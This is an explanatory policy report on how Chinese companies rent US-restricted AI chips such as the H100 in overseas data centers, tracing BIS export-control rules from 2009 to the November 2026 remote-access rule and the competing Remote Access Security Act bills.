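# How Chinese companies rent restricted AI chips in overseas data centers, and whether export controls should stop it

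## What it means to rent an AI chip, and who is restricted

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. American suppliers may not sell the most powerful ones to Chinese companies without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Chinese companies have still used such chips by renting them. The chip stays in a data center outside China, and the customer uses it over a network. US export law did not cover this practice for years because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers have needed licenses for much of this renting since November 19, 2026.

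In a typical rental, a company in Hangzhou might rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center for three months to train a language model. The chips belong to a company in Singapore and never enter China. Engineers in Hangzhou log in, upload their code and training data, start the run and monitor it remotely. When it finishes, they download the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and let the rental lapse. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, makes a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips.

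Governments try to control chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that an owner can physically prevent people from using hardware, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. In the Malaysian case, the hardware stays where the US government allowed it to go, but the part that is easy to copy goes to Hangzhou.

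### The parties to a rental

Up to seven different businesses can stand between the factory and the engineer who starts the training run.

| Party | Its part in the deal |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the chip (Nvidia, in the example) |
| Server maker | Builds the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine |
| Chip owner | Buys the servers and carries the cost (the Singaporean company) |
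| Data center operator | Supplies the building, power, cooling and network lines in Malaysia |
| Cloud seller | Runs the software through which customers get access, and bills them |
| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it on |
| End customer | Uses the chips (the company in Hangzhou) |

One company often fills several of these roles. A hyperscaler, one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft, typically owns the chips, runs many of its own buildings and sells access itself. A neocloud, a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips, may own the chips and lease the space. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026), Megaspeed International both built data centers across Southeast Asia, using billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

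The roles matter because export controls apply to the hardware as it moves between countries and users. A license may be required when the server maker ships to the chip owner, and again if the owner later sends the servers to another country (a reexport) or hands them to a different user in the same country (an in-country transfer). The end customer takes part in none of these steps. So the chip maker, despite its large export compliance department, may never have heard of the company in Hangzhou, even if a reseller that never handles the chips knows it well.

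BIS had begun to ask about remote users before November 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its January rule on sales to China itself, requires exporters who want the more lenient review to list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The buyer must also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who is behind it.

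### What the customer controls

"Renting a chip" covers at least three products, and they give the customer very different powers.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers with little or no provider software running on them, and installs its own operating system and training software. The provider keeps the servers running and can measure their power use and network traffic, but does not ordinarily see what they are computing.

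A virtual machine is a slice of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The provider runs software on the physical server that divides the hardware among customers. Nvidia advertises that a single H100 can serve up to seven separate users, but one virtual machine can also use all eight chips in a server, and a fast network can join hundreds of such machines. Virtual machines give the provider a little more oversight than bare metal does, because the provider's software runs underneath the customer's. However, the H100 has a "confidential computing" mode that hides a customer's code and data from the provider while the chip is processing them.

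The third product is a model's answers. The provider runs the model, and the customer sends text, gets text back, and pays per token. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Nvidia cites a benchmark from April 2026 in which an H100 ran GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, for about 9 cents per million tokens, and the newer B200 ran it for about 2 cents.

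Bare metal and virtual machines both let a customer train a model, provided it rents enough chips and they are linked closely enough to work on one job. Both are called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means raw computing power on which the customer runs its own software. Buying a model's answers does not allow training, because the customer has no access to the weights and cannot choose what the chip computes. The customer can save the answers and use them as training data, but it needs other chips for that. Some providers sell an intermediate service that adjusts an existing model on the customer's data. Whether the customer may then download the adjusted weights depends on the contract.

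### Training and inference

Training adjusts a model's weights using very large amounts of data. Sastry and colleagues describe it as the part of model development that uses the most compute, or processing capacity. Large training runs often use thousands of specialized chips in a single cluster. Developers usually then adjust the model further, including through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

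Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service runs many copies of its model at once, all day, for as long as it has users.

The same chip does both training and inference, and the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce enormous numbers of answers to be graded, so a good part of that training consists of inference. BIS does not separate the two when it writes about rental. In its January 2026 rule, it describes IaaS as "including AI model training and inference".

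For a rental policy, the difference between training a model and serving it to users is mostly one of timing. If a provider cuts off a company that has already trained its model and downloaded the weights, the company keeps the model, but a company that serves users from rented chips loses its service the same day unless it has chips elsewhere.

### How the rules measure a chip

Export controls need a number that separates a restricted chip from an ordinary one. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS (2023) defined as

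TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions per second, for the operation that makes up most of AI arithmetic: multiply two numbers and add a third. Chip makers count that as two operations in their data sheets, hence the 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it puts a chip that does many operations on short numbers on the same scale as one that does fewer on long numbers.

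For the H100, Nvidia's specifications give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second in the fastest version. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet explains that the rate without it is half as high. BIS counts only the "dense" rate, without the shortcut. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations, and since the data sheet has already counted each multiply-and-add twice, only the bit length remains:

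1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Using 16-bit numbers gives the same result, because the H100 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. If the results differ for different number lengths, the highest one counts.

The 2023 rule puts any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls in the same class if it has enough performance per square millimeter, which prevents chipmakers from avoiding the control by splitting one large processor into several small ones.

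TPP does not measure memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and the same processing performance, according to the think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The two chips therefore have the same TPP, although the H200 is the better product. The January 2026 rule adds a separate limit on memory speed for this reason. TPP is also a rate, so it does not measure how long anyone uses the chip. A thousand H100s have the same total TPP whether a customer rents them for an afternoon or for two years. This matters for rental because the November 2026 rule sets its licensing threshold at a total TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s.

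### Three meanings of "restricted"

Journalists often call a Chinese company "restricted" without explaining in what sense. The term has three common meanings with different legal consequences, and more than one can apply to the same company.

The narrowest concerns the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organizations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Huawei, the best-known name on the list, has been there since 2019. A supplier typically needs a license to send a listed organization any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. An ordinary office computer can therefore need a license, as an H100 does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes a requirement this broad for a Chinese organization that BIS later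 removed from the list. A separately incorporated subsidiary does not automatically inherit its parent's listing. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend such controls to affiliates, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

The headquarters test covers far more companies but far fewer items. It applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Such a company needs a license to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, so a subsidiary registered in Singapore still needs one if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The test dates from November 2023. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a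 later rule, some in the industry doubted that the test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) both report that BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed the requirement had been in force all along.

A company in China that is on no list may buy American laptops, office software and weaker chips like anyone else. It needs a license only for the best AI chips, because of where they are going, regardless of its own conduct. The invented company in Hangzhou is in this group. If it opened a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy H100s there, the subsidiary would also need a license under the headquarters test.

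Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export H200-class chips to users in China case by case, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. It has kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so on paper a company in Shenzhen has a better chance of getting an H200 at home than in Kuala Lumpur.

In all three senses, the restriction applied to receiving a chip, which a renter does not do. The headquarters test applied to the company taking delivery, so a chip owner with a Singaporean parent company passed even if it planned to rent every chip to customers in China.

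### The chip controls in brief

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. In October 2023 it simplified the technical thresholds, extended the license requirement to more countries and added the headquarters test. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and put new controls on the weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) recounts. The case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents began in January 2026. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a license for chips that they know will go into a data center serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the set size. The rule also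 adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-headquartered buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Three views of what to do

One view is that the United States should license access to a chip as it licenses the chip itself. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. A second view is that American and allied companies should rent chips to Chinese customers under supervision instead of selling them, because the owner of a rented chip can switch it off and can report large training runs to the government. Sastry and colleagues list a duty to report such runs among the options for cloud providers. A third view is that rental should stay open, for a reason close to one that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's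 chief executive, gave President Trump for keeping export controls loose in general. TechSpot reports that Huang argued that American companies that compete abroad help to push back Chinese rivals.

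## Why renting a chip was not an export

Under the EAR, a supplier needs a US export license only for the export, reexport or in-country transfer of a controlled item. Congress defined an item in the U.S. Code as a commodity, software or technology. Services are not items, and in 2009 BIS classed the sale of computing capacity as a service that sends no item to the customer. It kept that view for almost eighteen years.

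The Hangzhou company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia illustrates the reasoning, because no one sends it a chip, or a controlled program or design. The EAR applied to the server maker's shipment to Malaysia because the shipment moved an item, but before November 2026 a Singaporean buyer needed no license to receive the chips there. During the rental, the chips stay in their racks and keep the same owner. Only the model weights go to Hangzhou. The customer made them from its own code and data, and BIS never enforced its one control on model weights, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

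### Three letters about the cloud

For most of this period, this reading rested on advisory opinions, which are letters in which BIS tells one company how the rules apply to the facts it has described. Companies relied on these letters because the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted.

The view that renting a chip is not an export began with a letter that BIS sent on January 13, 2009, to a company that had asked about cloud computing and "grid" computing, which spreads a program over many loosely connected machines (BIS 2009). In the service the company described, customers stored data or ran preset programs, and the provider could not see what they ran. The company mainly asked whether the EAR covered the service if no controlled software or technology was transferred. BIS answered no, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting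 any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

Export controls still covered much else. A provider that sent the customer controlled software for connecting to the service was exporting that software. Providing manuals, instructions or consulting that were not publicly available was also an export. An American provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain weapons programs.

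BIS then considered who exports the data that a computation produces. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States and hold the authority of the party that benefits most from the transaction. A foreign customer who downloads the results gets that benefit but is outside the United States, and the provider does not get it even if it is in the United States, so on this reasoning neither is normally the exporter. By contrast, the law firm Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) warned that if an American company put controlled technical data in a cloud and a third party in India downloaded the data, the government would probably hold the company responsible.

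The company had also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality, and BIS answered that it did not have to. This mattered nearly as much to the later trade in AI chips as the main answer, because a cloud company could comply with the EAR while knowing very little about most of its customers.

One further answer, about computers already abroad, fits less comfortably with the rest. License Exception APP, which allowed certain computers to be shipped without an individual license, required that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria not have access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS held that this condition stayed in force even when the owner used the computer to provide a service that was itself outside the EAR. It made an exception only where the condition had become impractical, in clouds where a customer's work might run on any of many machines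 and nobody could tell which. So in 2009 BIS was already controlling remote use of some computers abroad by attaching a condition to their shipment. A customer who rents 1,000 identified servers for three months is in a very different situation from the one BIS excepted. BIS also warned at the end of the letter that different facts might lead to different obligations.

The second letter, from January 2011, is less relevant to chips. A cloud provider asked whether it needed licenses for its own foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. Showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS answered that the provider was not an exporter, so it could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this gets the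 concept backwards, because a deemed exporter is by definition someone who has not exported anything in the ordinary sense. BIS did not specify the customer's obligations, and Nixon Peabody concluded that this left only the customer responsible.

In November 2014 BIS extended this reading to software that customers use online without downloading it. A company that wanted to offer software this way had asked whether the 2009 letter covered it, and whether certain foreign governments would need a license to use encryption software that way. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) replied that the user sends data to a server and gets processed data back, so nobody exports the software and there is no basis for requiring a license. It added that an export of technology might still take place.

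At the end of the letter, BIS wrote that a supplier could ship the encryption software to a non-government operator in most foreign countries for use in a cloud storefront, and that no reexport would occur if government users then ran it remotely. An operator abroad could therefore lawfully receive an item and let others use it, even if those users might have needed a license to receive it themselves. The Singaporean owner and the Hangzhou company have the same arrangement, with chips in place of software.

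Critics saw the weakness at the time. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. Three years earlier, Villasenor's *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011) had urged the government to adapt rules built on physical movement. But the worry then was that controlled data would leak through the cloud. Nixon Peabody's advice to clients, for example, is mostly about where their data is stored and who can see it. Computing power was not yet scarce enough for many people to think it worth protecting.

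### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, BIS wrote that China was seeking advanced chips and "supercomputing capacity" to develop AI models that would help it surpass American military capabilities. Renting chips provides such capacity. But BIS used its usual tools, creating new classes of controlled chips and computers and new license requirements for shipments meant for certain uses in China, such as supercomputers. It did not change the definition of an export, so the letters of 2009 and 2014 applied to an H100 as they had to any other computer.

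The October 2023 rule left them in place too. In its summary, BIS listed eleven sets of changes, including five new "red flags" to help suppliers recognize suspicious orders, but none of the changes made remote access an export.

In the same document, BIS asked for public comment on its concern that Chinese developers would use infrastructure as a service to get around the chip controls. It asked providers what further regulation they could comply with, and how they would recognize a customer that was developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether another approach would address the concern at less cost to business. Comments were due by December 18, 2023. BIS did not impose a general license requirement aimed at such rentals until almost three years later.

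### A license to own, none to rent

The same 2023 rule contained the headquarters test. BIS promised to look favorably on license applications for most countries outside the arms-embargoed group, unless the buyer was headquartered in China.

The test depended only on who received the chips. A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy H100s, but the developer could rent them from a Singaporean owner without one, even if the building, the engineers and the finished model were the same in both cases.

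A subsidiary that owns chips can sell them or try to ship them to China, and no outside landlord can switch them off, while a tenant has only the access its contract gives it. A regulator worried mainly about smuggling would therefore have reason to treat owners more strictly. But BIS described its concern as the training of military AI, which gives it much less reason to do so, because a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns.

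BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part of this test covering the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR, as part of a worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, suppliers had to work out whether the older requirement still applied. BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026.

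BIS answered that the non-enforcement policy did not cover chips "for" companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applies to servers and other products that contain the chips. A Chinese subsidiary therefore could not get around the guidance by buying complete machines instead of loose processors.

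BIS gave data centers that were already running a reprieve "until further notice". It said that "bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) took this to cover data centers that may have received chips without a required license. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. BIS did not forgive the original shipments, and in the same document it directed companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations.

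The guidance contains nothing about renting, so Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through a Singaporean owner. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's later claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

### Did the statute require this reading?

If the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) required BIS to treat chip rental as something other than an export, only Congress could change that. Otherwise, the gap lasted because successive administrations chose to leave it. ECRA governed every chip rule from 2022 onward, but BIS wrote its letters before Congress passed the act. In the 2009 letter, BIS relied on its own regulations and cited no statute.

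One argument that BIS had no choice is based on the statute that grants the power. In the section of the U.S. Code headed *Authority of the President*, Congress gave the president control over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. It also gave him control over the activities of Americans, but only those related to a closed list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Renting computing power to a commercial AI company is not on the list. Congress added foreign security services to the list in December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, but did not mention cloud computing.

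The history of the word "export" also suggests that renting a chip was not an export. Since 2016 the definition in BIS's *Export* (2025) has begun with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". In 2018 Congress put nearly the same phrase into ECRA, when BIS's letters on the cloud had been public for years. A court might well infer that Congress accepted how BIS applied the term. It would also be odd to propose the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add remote access to the statute, if the statute plainly covered it already.

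The argument that renting a chip is an export starts with a word Congress changed when it borrowed BIS's definition. BIS wrote that export "means" the events it lists, but Congress, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2019), wrote that export "includes" them, which ordinarily leaves room for others. BIS's own definition also covers some transfers in which nothing crosses a border. For example, a person in the United States who transfers control of certain spacecraft to a foreigner has made an export, even if the spacecraft stays in orbit throughout. The argument is that if transferring control of a satellite can be an export, so can transferring control of a server.

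Congress also stated, in the U.S. Code's declaration of policy for export controls, that the system must have the flexibility to adapt to new threats. It told the president to control exports "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". This means that an export that would need a license as a sale also needs one as part of a loan or a joint venture, but the phrase applies only if there is an export. In the same declaration, however, Congress asked for controls only to the extent necessary.

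BIS's conduct is better evidence that it had room to act. In 2016 it revised its definitions by regulation, without a new statute, partly to clarify how the controls apply to software and technology in the cloud. In the 2023 rule it wrote that ECRA allows it to impose controls without first publishing a proposal. BIS has also asked cloud providers what further rules they could accept, so it presumably believes it may write more.

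The two sides are partly answering different questions. Under the statute's definitions, it is hard to conclude that a customer in Hangzhou has received a chip that never left Malaysia, so BIS's old view was the natural one on that narrow point. But that view did not require BIS to let suppliers ship chips to a data center they knew would serve Chinese developers. The shipment itself is an export on anyone's reading, and BIS had been attaching conditions on remote use to computer shipments since at least 2009.

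BIS took this route in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which places the license requirement on the export, reexport or transfer of the chips. BIS called this "a logical extension of existing controls". Congress had passed no new law to allow it. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it.

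The statutory argument is harder for chips that are already installed. Under the new rule, a data center owner needs a license if it begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived. Nothing is shipped at that point, so BIS has to rely on the definition of an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user. The 2009 letter did not address whether a chip has a new "end user" when someone logs in from another country. If the rented server is in Virginia, the definition does not apply, because Congress limited it to changes within a foreign country. To require an export license for that rental, BIS would have to adopt the broad reading of "export" that it declined in 2009, or wait for Congress to amend the statute.

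## The case for licensing access like an export

Supporters of licensing argue that renting defeats the purpose of the chip controls, which is to deny Chinese developers the computing capacity for military AI. The Hangzhou company can rent the H100s it is barred from buying from the Singaporean owner, who buys them in its place. It can then train the same model, because a rented chip performs as well as an owned one. Controlling only ownership therefore moves some spending abroad without reducing the company's computing power.

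Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summarized the case in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, complained in a release from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that foreign countries can get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party praising the bill as a way to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips through the cloud.

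Outside Congress, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and representatives of three AI policy groups signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). They cite a Barron's report that Tencent, which is barred from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200), gained access to 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud provider. They also quote a Tencent cloud executive who called the shortage of chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI. If Chinese chipmakers cannot fill that shortage, renting weakens the constraint that the controls are meant to impose.

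In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the research institute IAPS estimates how much renting adds to China's supply of AI compute. If China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, its total access to advanced AI compute rises by about 60 percent. That implies it would have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals. The estimate depends on the reported figure, but even half as much rented capacity would be a large addition.

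The letter's signers would not limit the control to military customers, and they cite a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to explain why. The study examined thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts and found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. If so, a provider that screens out defense contractors will miss most of the companies that supply the military. The study does not show that any of those suppliers trained their products on rented American chips, so it supports a broad control only for someone who already thinks that general AI capability in China will reach the military.

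Treating rentals like sales does not require banning either. BIS already reviews sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, so if it applied Huizenga's principle literally, it would also consider applications to rent them. Many supporters want tighter limits on both sales and rentals, but they need a further argument about how much computing power China should have.

### From a ban to a grant of power

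Members of the House first tried to stop the practice with a ban. In July 2023, two Democrats, Jeff Jackson and Jasmine Crockett, and two Republicans, Rich McCormick and Michael Lawler, introduced the CLOUD AI Act (Akin, *House Members Introduce Bipartisan CLOUD AI Act*, 2023). They wrote in its findings that Chinese entities were still developing AI by buying cloud access to chips they could no longer import. BIS asked the public about the same problem three months later.

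The operative part of AGORA's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* is one sentence. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" American persons and subsidiaries from supporting the remote use of controlled AI chips by an entity located in China or Macau. The bill has no licensing procedure, no minimum size and no test of what the customer is doing.

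Even this severe ban would not have covered the Malaysian rental, because it applied to Americans who provide support, and the owner of those chips is Singaporean. It also depended on where the customer was located, so a Chinese company could have rented from an American provider through a subsidiary in Singapore. The House Foreign Affairs Committee received the bill the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* shows no later action.

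Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a different design in April 2024. His first *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 8152, would have added remote access to the activities that the president may control under ECRA, wherever the chip was, but would not itself have banned anything. It covered items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of goods, software and technology subject to specific controls, when a foreign person's use of them over a network might pose a serious risk. Lawler's examples included using hacking tools and training a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons. The House passed the bill on September 9, 2024. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, the last step listed in POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

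### The text the House passed in 2026

Lawler introduced a successor, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

The bill depends on a new definition. In the version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the House sent to the Senate, remote access has these elements:

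- a foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent";
- it runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

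The Hangzhou company meets the first element because an H100 in Malaysia remains under US export jurisdiction, and it meets the second, third and fourth as soon as its engineers log in. Whether BIS can require a license therefore depends on the Secretary's determination.

Lawler dropped the 2024 bill's examples of dangerous use and its limit to the Control List. Jurisdiction under ECRA also extends to the vast range of ordinary goods and software not on that list. The bill before the House named no country and covered every foreign person, but Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, said on the House floor that it covered only people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. His description fits the Senate's version of the bill.

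Passing H.R. 2683 would not immediately change anything for the Hangzhou company. The Secretary would first have to make the determination, and BIS would have to write a regulation requiring licenses. The Secretary must keep one committee in each chamber informed of planned regulations, the risk they address and their likely effect on the US economy, but does not need either committee's approval. The bill sets no deadline and does not require BIS to regulate at all, although Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said that it "demands that the administration act".

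If BIS required a license for remote access, ECRA's existing penalties would apply to violations. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for three months costs about $4.4 million, so a provider that rented them out without a required license would risk a civil penalty of nearly $9 million. BIS could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or providing such access to others, which a cloud company with many foreign customers might fear more than the fine.

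Because Lawler's bill includes the word "negligent," a provider could be liable without knowing who its customer was. The bill keeps the higher standard of intent for criminal cases, so carelessness alone would expose a provider only to civil penalties. The drafting is still odd, because it applies negligence to the foreign person's access, although the careless party would usually be the provider.

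### Ordinary software and small customers

A dentist in Toronto might keep accounts with an American program on a server in Ohio. The server and the program are under US jurisdiction, and the dentist is a foreign person connecting over the internet from somewhere else. Under the House text, only the Secretary's determination distinguishes the dentist from the company in Hangzhou. The same is true of a student in Shanghai who rents one chip for an afternoon, because the bill sets no minimum size.

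IAPS, which wants a law, also warns that a bill drafted too broadly would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services. It says the House definition appears to cover software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program online. That category includes AI models. The Commerce Department has already told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, but IAPS finds it unclear whether the department's current powers extend to someone who only uses a model over the internet. The House bill would probably grant that power, although its sponsors presented it as a measure about chips. IAPS does not conclude that Congress should leave software out, but it recommends careful limits if software is included.

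Supporters answer that the bill restricts nobody by itself. The signers of the February letter describe it as extending existing authority without creating new restrictions, and Huizenga praised the "authority and flexibility" it would give every administration. BIS's first use of its power over remote access partly supports this answer, since the size threshold in the November 2026 rule excludes the dentist and the student. But BIS chose that threshold and can lower it, so companies would have to trust the discretion of future officials.

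Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Wyden introduced their own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons on December 17, 2025. It differs greatly from the House bills and would write more of the limits into the law.

| | House bill, 2023 | House bill, 2024 | House bill, 2026 | Senate bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Ban within 180 days | Power to regulate | Power to regulate | Power to regulate, for 10 years |
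| Items | Controlled AI chips | Commerce Control List | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Commerce Control List |
| Customers | Entities located in China or Macau | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Services | Remote use with American support | Any network access | Any network access | Infrastructure as a service only |
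| Risk | No test | Use "may pose" a serious risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |

The Senate bill would not cover the dentist, who is Canadian and rents no infrastructure. It also applies a headquarters test, which the 2023 ban lacked. The bill would require a public report within a year on topics including how to reduce compliance costs and protect license applicants' privacy.

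These limits also make it less effective against the customers it targets. The Senate definition omits platform as a service, in which the provider runs the underlying machines and the customer brings code and data. IAPS points out that a company can train a model this way, so a developer could keep training on the same chips by buying a different product from the same provider. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, including any managed service on which a customer can develop, train or run an AI model, while keeping the limit to the Commerce Control List.

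The risk test may be the bigger problem. Under the Senate wording, the Secretary must determine that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, and the examples are extreme: models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The list is not exhaustive, but the Hangzhou company is still training its general language model, so it is hard to say what risk that use has demonstrated. The House's "could pose" wording suits a policy of denying capability in advance much better, but it covers nearly everything.

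### Why supporters want a statute as well as a rule

Supporters made most of their case for a law before November 2026, while BIS still had no rule on remote access in force. The later rule weakens some of their arguments more than others.

An express grant of authority from Congress would still remove doubt about whether BIS can require licenses for remote access, including access to chips that are already installed. McCormick said in December 2025 that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access. Less than a year later, BIS found a way to require such licenses under existing law. A company contesting the rule could now quote McCormick. The signers of the February letter made the narrower claim that ECRA does not explicitly authorize BIS to regulate remote access.

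Permanence is a weaker reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act than it seems, because the act gives BIS a power but doesn't require BIS to use it. Amo reminded the House that President Trump had discarded President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which addressed remote access, without replacing it. The act would outlast an administration, but a later one could still repeal the November rule on its first day and comply fully with the act. Only a mandatory provision like the one in the 2023 bill would prevent that. The power in the Senate bill would also expire after ten years.

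Supporters' clearest remaining reason for licensing access is that BIS has no foreign shipment or transfer to license when the data center is inside the United States. The House definition would cover the rental of chips in Virginia, because it only requires the customer and the chip to be in different places. The Senate definition would also cover it if the customer logged in from abroad, but apparently not if the customer's engineers worked from an office in California.

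### The annual defense bill

Neither version has passed the Senate on its own. Supporters have therefore turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Lawler submitted the House text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adding a requirement for a yearly report on how the Chinese military's cyber force uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, endorsed both bills that month in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), the House passed its defense bill in July on a mostly party-line vote, while the Senate's was stalled.

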